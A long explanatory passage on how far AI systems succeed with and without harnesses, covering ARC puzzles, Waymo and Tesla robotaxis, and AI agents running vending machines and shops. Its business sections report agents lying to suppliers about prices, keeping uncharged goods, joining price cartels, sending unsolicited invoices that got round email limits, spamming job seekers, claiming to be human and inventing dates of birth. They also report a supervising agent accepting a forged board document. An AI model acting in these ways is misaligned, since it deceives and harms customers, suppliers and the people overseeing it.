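ARC Prize considers this demand reasonable and believes a future general AI should be able to meet it. But the human testers could remember earlier moves without having to rely on notes, so in this respect the adapter gives the model conditions closer to theirs. Harnesses that let the model run code go further. In one called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools,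 because the human testers had no code interpreter.

Both kinds of puzzle also suit systems that check their own work. A grid puzzle comes with examples for testing a program. In a game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and the next frame shows whether a prediction was right. The wholesaler's customers do not always react the same way, so a harness that tests programs against exact feedback would probably help less with them.

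A high score on the grid puzzles does not require a general-purpose model. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on Kaggle's ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. ARC Prize has never treated a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of general intelligence, and it describes its games as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

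## Self-driving: sensors, maps, service areas and remote staff

A robotaxi is a taxi with no driver on board. Driving mistakes cannot be undone, and other road users can be unpredictable. Robotaxi companies therefore combine their driving models with sensors, safety checks and support staff, and limit where the cars may go. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

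### From sensors to steering

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a cyclist who is approaching a parked van. Cameras record colours, signs and brake lights. Lidar measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and radar measures how fast objects are approaching. A perception network turns these signals into a description of the scene, with a cyclist 25 metres ahead moving at 5 metres per second and a stationary van beyond. A prediction network estimates what each road user will do, and may give an 80% chance that the cyclist swings out around the van. A planner compares possible paths and picks one that slows the car and leaves room for the cyclist. Other software checks this path for collisions before it reaches the steering and brakes. The cycle repeats several times a second.

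Many systems also store a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and traffic signals. The software works out the car's position by matching sensor readings to the map. The map also includes things the sensors cannot detect yet, such as a stop sign hidden by a lorry. But it can be out of date and omit recent changes, such as a lane that a road crew closed that morning.

### Separate modules or one network

*AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) describes two ways to combine data from a car's sensors. Engineers can train a separate network for each sensor and merge the results, or train one network on all the signals together. They face the same choice for the whole task of driving.

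In a modular design, engineers can inspect each stage to find out whether perception missed a cyclist or the planner left too little room. But each stage passes on only a summary. If perception reports just the cyclist's position and speed, the planner can't use the fact that the cyclist glanced over one shoulder. A single network trained end to end, from sensor data to the car's path, can learn to use the glance, but when it chooses a bad path, engineers have more trouble finding out why.

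Tesla uses cameras but not lidar, and trains a network to turn video into driving commands. Waymo combines cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps. It has also moved towards end-to-end training, but its network still outputs objects and road layouts that other software can check. The companies differ less in their use of large networks than in the sensors, maps and checks around them.

### Service areas and levels of automation

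The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. It is part of the scale of automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by US insurers, explains the upper levels:

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
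|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | At most helps with steering or with speed | Drives |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives in specified conditions | Sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Drives in specified conditions | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives in all conditions | Nothing |

Waymo's cars are at Level 4, and no Level 5 vehicle exists. These levels of driving automation define whether the system includes a human driver. Tesla sells private owners Full Self-Driving, which needs constant supervision, while its Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver. The claim "Tesla's cars drive themselves" therefore means something different for each.

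The level does not indicate how large the domain is. A shuttle that circles one car park and a taxi that covers San Francisco can both be Level 4. An operator can also make its cars safer by shrinking the domain, as Waymo did in 2026. Until November, it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Other reports count 15 areas.

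In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways, according to a letter from the US road safety regulator acknowledging the recall (NHTSA, 2026). The problem came back, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar it from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department's reason as "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones".

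Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. For now, the remedy is to keep them off freeways while engineers work on a fix. In May, Waymo had also changed where its cars operate because of a defect on flooded roads, according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). But on 18 November, it paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

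### Advice from a distance

When the driving software cannot resolve a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to remote staff. A staff member looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path, and the software determines whether and how to follow the advice. Seven companies described these arrangements in letters to US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that remote staff cannot steer Aurora's driverless trucks. Waymo's letter describes a similar system, in which advice arrives within seconds on average and the car's software resolves most requests before a staff member answers.

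Tesla gives its remote staff more control. As a last resort, they can take over a car that is moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. By July 2026, Tesla had reported a crash that officials classified as a remote operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help. Waymo's staffing figures still put an upper limit on the average time its staff could spend helping per ride. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Those agents work a combined 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, and the cars complete more than 400,000 rides in that time. Even if every agent were always busy, each ride would get less than two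 minutes of an agent's time on average.

Waymo's remote staff therefore advise the cars rather than secretly driving them. Their help may still be essential, because a car that needs 20 seconds of advice to get past roadworks might otherwise be unable to finish the ride.

The companies also told Markey that their software would not follow unsafe advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after an agent gave the car incorrect information. Software can reject a suggested path that would hit an object it has detected, but it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer to a question it could not answer itself.

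### When many cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sends a request for a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed.

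Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages during San Francisco's December power outage, each lasting at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo told The Voice that just over 800 robotaxis had entered the area, so some stopped more than once, though some reports treated 1,593 as the number of stalled cars. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes to reach Waymo.

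Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so 70 agents can handle 140 a minute. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, 50 arrive every minute and the agents are idle most of the time. If 800 cars in a blackout each send one every two minutes, 400 arrive every minute and the queue grows by 260 a minute. Average demand is a poor guide to staffing because the cars, like repeated attempts by one model, can all get stuck for the same reason.

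Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems only partly right, because software that needed fewer confirmations would also have prevented much of the backlog. Stanford CIS points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, a problem remote staff may struggle to resolve if they handle each car separately.

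Similarly, on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge in San Francisco's holiday gridlock and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked California for rules that cover emergencies, writing that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough", according to KQED.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts below follow from its published differences:

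| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on surface streets and count every crash regardless of fault. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. This weighting matters because human injury-crash rates vary widely, from 1.95 vehicles per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

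The comparison also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. The count of three serious crashes is small, but even the upper end of its 95% interval, about nine, would be 85% below the human figure. Deaths are too rare to compare separately, because at the US average of about 1.25 per 100 million miles, only three or four people would have died over this distance.

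IIHS independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles. Counting the incidents its researchers judged an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, it found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the Austin sample was small. For injury crashes, the overall reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

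The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is therefore strong. It does not cover freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened, or places with much snow. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so the advantage over a sober, alert driver is probably smaller. Crash counts also leave out other harms, such as a stalled robotaxi blocking an ambulance.

No comparable figures exist for Tesla. In October, the regulator NHTSA estimated that there were 1,000 Tesla Robotaxis (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Tesla's new Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service, Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Four happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and the two that caused injuries had test drivers on board, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri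 İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so Tesla's eight crashes could reflect either a high rate or a low one.

### General models as drivers

A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, can describe a street and suggest what a driver should do. DriveBench, a benchmark from 2025, tested twelve such models with questions about road scenes. The models often gave plausible answers even when the images were degraded or missing, so they were probably relying on general knowledge and the wording of the questions.

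Waymo's researchers went further with EMMA, a 2024 research model built on Google's Gemini. EMMA took in camera images and a route instruction, and wrote the car's future positions as text. It predicted human drivers' paths well on recorded journeys, but it could handle only a few frames at a time, used no lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computation. Recordings also do not change when the model makes a mistake, so these tests could not show how small errors add up on a real road and can put the car in positions that are rare in its training data.

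Both tests used models much older than those on sale in late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. Slow reasoning is a more lasting problem. At 50 km/h a car travels almost 70 metres in five seconds, so a model that reasons for that long cannot respond in time to a child who runs into the road. It could still help with slower decisions, such as working out what a handwritten detour sign means, while a faster network drives the car.

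### What "AI can drive" means at each boundary

| Boundary | What would be driving | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | A network that turns one set of images into a path | Good predictions on recorded journeys |
| Served model | A general model that reasons before it answers | Answers to questions about road scenes, too slow for emergencies |
| Model with general tools | A general model connected to cameras, maps and controls | No public taxi service works this way |
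| Model with a task-specific harness | The driving networks with their sensors, maps and safety checks | Low crash rates on Waymo's approved streets |
| Whole deployment | The cars plus remote staff, depots and people who retrieve stuck vehicles | Over 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 |

Waymo's crash statistics come from the whole deployment, but its safety record is probably due mostly to the car. Advice from remote staff takes seconds to arrive, which is too slow to prevent a collision, and Waymo does not use them for that purpose. Their advice does help cars complete trips, and nobody outside the company knows how many rides would fail without it. The ride count that Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* is therefore evidence only about the whole deployment.

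### From a demonstration to a service

Google began its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, in 2009. In 2015, one of its cars carried a blind man through Austin with nobody else on board. The company opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and began limited operation in Austin in 2024, nine years after that ride.

A successful demonstration is weak evidence of safety because serious crashes are so rare. If a system has $\lambda$ serious crashes per million miles, the chance that it drives $N$ million miles without one is

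$$e^{-\lambda N}$$

This chance falls below 5% once $N$ exceeds about $3/\lambda$. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 such crashes per million miles, so a company's cars would need to drive roughly 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. Even a system thousands of times more dangerous than a human driver would probably complete a 100-mile demonstration without such a crash.

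Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles about 14 years after the project began. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Data*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues put the total at 7.14 million by October 2023 and found 85% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The total has since grown 38-fold, while the estimated reduction has stayed almost the same. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026).

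Sceptics who pointed to the slow early years would thus have badly underestimated the later growth. People who expected a wide service soon after the first demonstrations were also wrong, because rare situations took years to handle. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars still meet unexpected situations as they enter more cities. Roadworks are keeping them off freeways seventeen years after the project began.

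## Running a company: from simulated shops to real ones

Unlike driving a robotaxi, running a company involves several different jobs. Someone has to do the office work, manage stock and money for months, deal with people who may lie, choose what to sell, sign the contracts, and answer for mistakes. An agent that finds the wholesaler's late orders may still be bad at bargaining with suppliers, so the results of these experiments depend on which jobs they test.

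### Office work

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere released TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm, in December 2024. Its 175 tasks include analysing spreadsheets, arranging meetings and fixing code. The agent can message simulated colleagues, whose replies come from a language model. The best agent at launch used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and completed 24% of the tasks. One agent could not find the colleague it needed on the chat system, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

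*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result. When the benchmark launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These projects are much longer than most of TheAgentCompany's tasks, and one unusable file can spoil a whole project, which helps explain the lower score. Both scores come from models far behind those available in late 2026, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

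In both tests, the work ends when the agent submits it. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long after they are made.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could manage a simple business for months. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which studies AI agents by having them run businesses. In the simulation, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine's location. It can search the web, email suppliers, check its balance and keep notes. A second agent plays a human helper who stocks the machine, collects cash and sets prices on request. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time.

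A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and ordinary software calculates sales. Suppose the software is set to sell ten cans a day at $2.00 and to cut sales by 2% for every 1% increase in price. At $2.20, the machine sells eight cans and takes in $17.60 instead of $20. The software then adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and range of products.

Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with cash and inventory worth $2,218 on average, and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. One person who played for five hours reached $844, though over fewer simulated days. Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales.

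Most failures began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, although the goods might not arrive until later in the day. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again later. Instead, Sonnet declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with "total nuclear legal intervention". In its worst run, o3-mini wrote its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so the harness carried out none of them.

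More memory did not prevent this. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini the last 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of the record, and it did worse with more tokens. Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its context window filled up. A more likely explanation is that the agent's own messages kept the mistake going, because every email about the supposed crisis became part of its next input.

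### A full year with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs has since replaced this test with a harder one. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulation lasts a year and only the final bank balance counts. Suppliers may overcharge, change the terms of a deal or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The harness also has better tools for notes and reminders. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares three newer models with earlier versions:

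| Earlier model | Average balance | Newer model | Average balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |

The models share a harness, so the rise from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.7 is probably due to the model. Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, unlike the models of early 2025. They also find good prices by bargaining or switching suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times Astra's balance.

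A model may also recognize that it is in a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in a test of running a simulated vending machine for a year. The model recalled from the test's original paper that each simulated product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trick and customers' complaints as test questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its suspicions may have lowered its score, in which case the test understates how well it would run a real machine.

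Dishonesty can also raise the final balance. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. In a version where agents run competing machines, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Astra earned the most and never lied, so a high score does not require deception. A real firm that fixed prices could face prosecution, but the simulated balance does not include this risk.

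### A real fridge in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a similar experiment with real goods. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the model.

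Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order harmful items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When Anthropic employees began ordering tungsten cubes, it quoted prices without checking its costs and sold them at a loss. It gave employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days. It also claimed for a while to be a person and promised to wear a blue blazer when delivering goods.

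### Procedures and a chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in a second phase. Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had added a customer database, a web browser, reminders and a way to collect payment before ordering. The stock list now showed what Claudius had paid for each item.

One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before it answered a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates became longer, but both were more realistic.

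A supervising agent called Seymour Cash helped much less. After Anthropic added it, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects the shop may have begun to make money despite Cash. Both agents ran the same model, so Cash had many of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct. An agent that only designed and ordered merchandise was more useful, partly because Claudius could then concentrate on food and drinks.

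Anthropic did not vary the model and the harness separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed, and customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. Still, the procedure and the visible costs are the most plausible reason Claudius made fewer sales at a loss, since they gave it the information it had previously failed to look up.

The agents remained poor at judging what people told them. They were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions months in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted one person's unsupported account of a vote and announced that an employee had become the chief executive.

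Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), the reporters talked it into giving away all its stock, as well as a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. They also forged a board document that suspended Cash's powers, and Cash accepted it. A harness could block this trick by accepting changes of authority only through a channel customers cannot use, but that restriction would not help Claudius judge whether an ordinary complaint is true.

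### Shops with human staff

Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that opened in April 2026. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company signed a three-year lease, and Luna designed the shop, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna also chooses the products and prices, while employees greet customers and restock shelves. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that its shops have no human "decision-makers". In each shop, a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries.

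These agents have made mistakes that a manager on the premises would probably have avoided. Luna ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). According to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026), an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café in Stockholm that had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A better model might have asked what equipment the café had, but it would still have needed a camera or a description to know what was in the kitchen.

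In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it had written and needed a reminder.

Early press reports are a poor guide to whether such shops can make money. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared two weeks after the café opened. But a café run by AI attracts curious visitors, and high sales do not guarantee a profit. By September, Andon Market was losing money, and it had no customers when a reporter visited, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to promote Andon Labs. If the publicity is worth more to the company than the losses, the shop could stay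 open for years without being a viable business.

### Starting a business from nothing

Two experiments in 2026 also let the agents choose their business. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. None earned anything from a customer, and most were paused more than half the time.

Qwen 3.8 offered paid checks of public software projects. When email providers blocked its advertising, it sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. The payment service Stripe delivers invoices itself, so they bypassed the limits on the agent's email. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of job seekers from a public forum and sent them so many offers of help with their résumés that one of them complained publicly. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled the invoices.

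Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports a similar test with newer models and more money. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and the businesses ran for 77 hours from 30 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, the rules banned unsolicited messages, required delivery within 24 hours, and excluded products that a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

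| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. Astra ranked first because it spent the least, and an agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Fable was the only model that made regular sales, mostly of energy-code reports for builders and funeral programmes printed the same day.

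Fable's five businesses spent about $1,711 to earn $698. Of the people who clicked on their advertisements, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If Fable had reached 4% with the same spending and average order, it would have earned about $1,640 and almost broken even. The test also lasted only three days, and many new businesses run by people would lose money in that time. These agents could not quickly find enough customers at a reasonable cost, but the results are weak evidence about how a business would do after six months.

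Some founders now use agents in place of employees. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes businesses in which agents answer sales emails and monitor finances. The founders still own these businesses and can step in at any time, so the revenue reflects what founder and agents achieve together. A founder's account may also leave out the hours spent choosing the product and correcting the agents' work.

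### Which failures remain

Better models seem to account for most of the improvement in keeping a simulated business running for a year. The harness probably contributed more to reducing below-cost sales in Project Vend. Stricter prompts reduced unwise discounts but did not make the agents reliable against people determined to deceive them.

Some of the remaining failures look easier to fix than others. A harness could give Mona a list of the café's equipment and show Luna the attendance policy before any decision about staff. Finding customers is harder, because the agent has to work out what people want and will pay for, and feedback is slow. A failed advertisement costs money and may not show whether the product, price or wording was at fault. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, which earlier GPT models had not done, so dishonesty may become a bigger problem as models improve.

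### What people did and who was responsible

Descriptions of firms run by agents often leave out the people. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company states that agents "make all business decisions" for its seven office vending machines. The same passage adds that Andon Labs may help with ordering and restocking for a fee. People also did essential work in the other experiments with real money:

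| Experiment | What people did | What people provided |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Restocked the fridges, checked purchases and stopped illegal deals | The premises and the means of payment |
| Andon Market and the café | Served customers, restocked and corrected the agents | The leases, which Andon Labs signed |
| Bottleneck Labs | Stopped two runs and cancelled invoices | Computers, bank accounts and payment accounts |
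| Make Me a Million-Bench | Received requests for help, including 21 from Astra | Bank accounts, debit cards and payment accounts |

Andon Labs had to sign the leases because an AI agent is not a legal person under US law. It cannot own property, make a contract in its own name or be sued. A company can do these things, but people normally set it up and direct it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that US law might allow software to control a limited liability company with no human members, though other scholars dispute this.

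A company that uses an agent is still responsible for what the agent tells customers. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for wrong information that its website's chatbot gave a passenger. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, the people or companies behind an agent would probably be responsible if it made an illegal onion contract or sent an invoice for work nobody ordered.

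The lack of a legal identity also causes practical problems. Many sign-up forms ask for a date of birth, which an agent does not have. In Andon Labs' December test, Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up, while Fable refused to, because it would be "a false statement about identity". Astra would not accept a website's terms of service on behalf of a business. An honest agent therefore has to ask a person to complete such forms, however capable its model is.

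## What may count as the system's own ability

The people who signed the leases for Andon Labs' shops were clearly not part of the AI. It is harder to decide whether human work counts as part of the AI when it consists of prompts and code that someone wrote before the task began. Ryan Greenblatt's ARC system, in which GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 programs per puzzle, started an argument about this in 2024.

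### The moon landing

In a forum discussion, a critic objected that Greenblatt had not shown a language model solving ARC puzzles. The solver combined a language model with Greenblatt's harness and a program search, and the critic thought most of the intelligence had come from Greenblatt.

Greenblatt answered by imagining a sceptic who thinks humans are not really intelligent because they could never send anyone to the moon. When told about the 1969 moon landing, the sceptic credits it to humans plus culture, organizations and science, rather than to humans themselves. The sceptic is right that nobody could have done it alone, but few people would conclude that humans lack intelligence.

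Greenblatt also pointed out that the system would score almost nothing with GPT-2 or GPT-3 in place of GPT-4o, because those models can barely write code. The system therefore needs a capable model, but that doesn't settle how to divide the credit, since the score also drops without Greenblatt's prompts. He accepted some of the credit and compared his six days of work with the hundreds or thousands of researcher-years behind GPT-4o. That comparison is weak, because years of work also went into Python, and nobody credits the interpreter with solving the puzzles.

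More usefully, he asked what such systems would never be able to do. The critic answered, for example, that they would not become good at controlling robots in unfamiliar settings. Another commenter said that the claim that ARC needs a model combined with a symbolic tool, such as an interpreter, would be false if a model took the puzzles as a prompt and wrote the answers itself. Within months, OpenAI's o3 did so for most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it attempted, though it had trained on many of the public ones.

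### CICERO and the case for separate names

The critic's best example was CICERO, a system from Meta that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Planning software predicted the other players' moves and chose CICERO's. A language model wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters removed bad ones. Someone who concluded from CICERO's wins that language models are good at strategy would be crediting the wrong component.

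The critic added that researchers know how to scale up a language model, by training a larger one on more data, but have no such method for a custom combination of parts. Some cognitive scientists do treat a group of people and their equipment, such as those behind the moon landing, as a single thinking system, so the critic did not find the sceptic's position absurd.

In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott gives two reasons to use separate names for language models and for software that adds other components to them. The first is practical, since someone building a mathematics tutor needs to know whether the reliable answers came from a model alone or from a model with a calculator. The second is theoretical. If a model trained only on text can work out what other people believe, that supports the view that language alone is enough to learn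 this skill, unless the model succeeds only with an added memory system.

In Greenblatt's system, GPT-4o wrote every program that could become an answer and the harness only tested and selected them, whereas in CICERO, software other than the language model chose the moves. Both systems are more than a language model, as Trott would insist, but the ARC result is much better evidence about what the language model itself can do.

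The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that tools can be part of a mind. Their parity principle holds that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking when it does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside. In their example, Inga remembers a museum's address, while Otto, who has a poor memory, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. By this principle the notebook is part of Otto's memory, and an agent's file of notes would be part of the agent. But the principle is about where thinking happens, so it doesn't settle the ARC dispute, which was about who did the thinking. If a friend had written the answers to an exam in Otto's notebook, Otto's mark would be weak evidence of his own ability.

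### Four criteria

Human knowledge in the harness is the most direct reason to doubt that an ability belongs to the model. ARC Prize's replay of recorded moves is an extreme case, and most cases are less clear. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports a success rate of 35.1% for one model's protein designs, with "minimal human involvement" beyond the initial prompt. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, that prompt was about 16,000 words long, and Claude also had established design programs and up to 12,500 hours of processor time. A prompt that long can contain much of an expert's method, so the result is good evidence that Claude can carry out such a method but weaker evidence that it could devise one.

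Some human knowledge built into a system does little to give away the answer. Anthropic's *agents in biology* lists mistakes agents make when using genetic databases, such as treating partial genomes as complete. A search tool that filters out partial genomes would contain expert knowledge, but the agent would still have to answer the biological question. Training data can also contain knowledge of the task, as o3's did, so applying this criterion only to the harness would be inconsistent.

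If a harness also works on unfamiliar tasks, its author probably did not build in the answers. The Duke harness passed this test on one ARC game and failed it on another. Greenblatt expected a general-purpose harness to do substantially worse on ARC than his own, which suggests that much of his prompt writing was specific to those puzzles.

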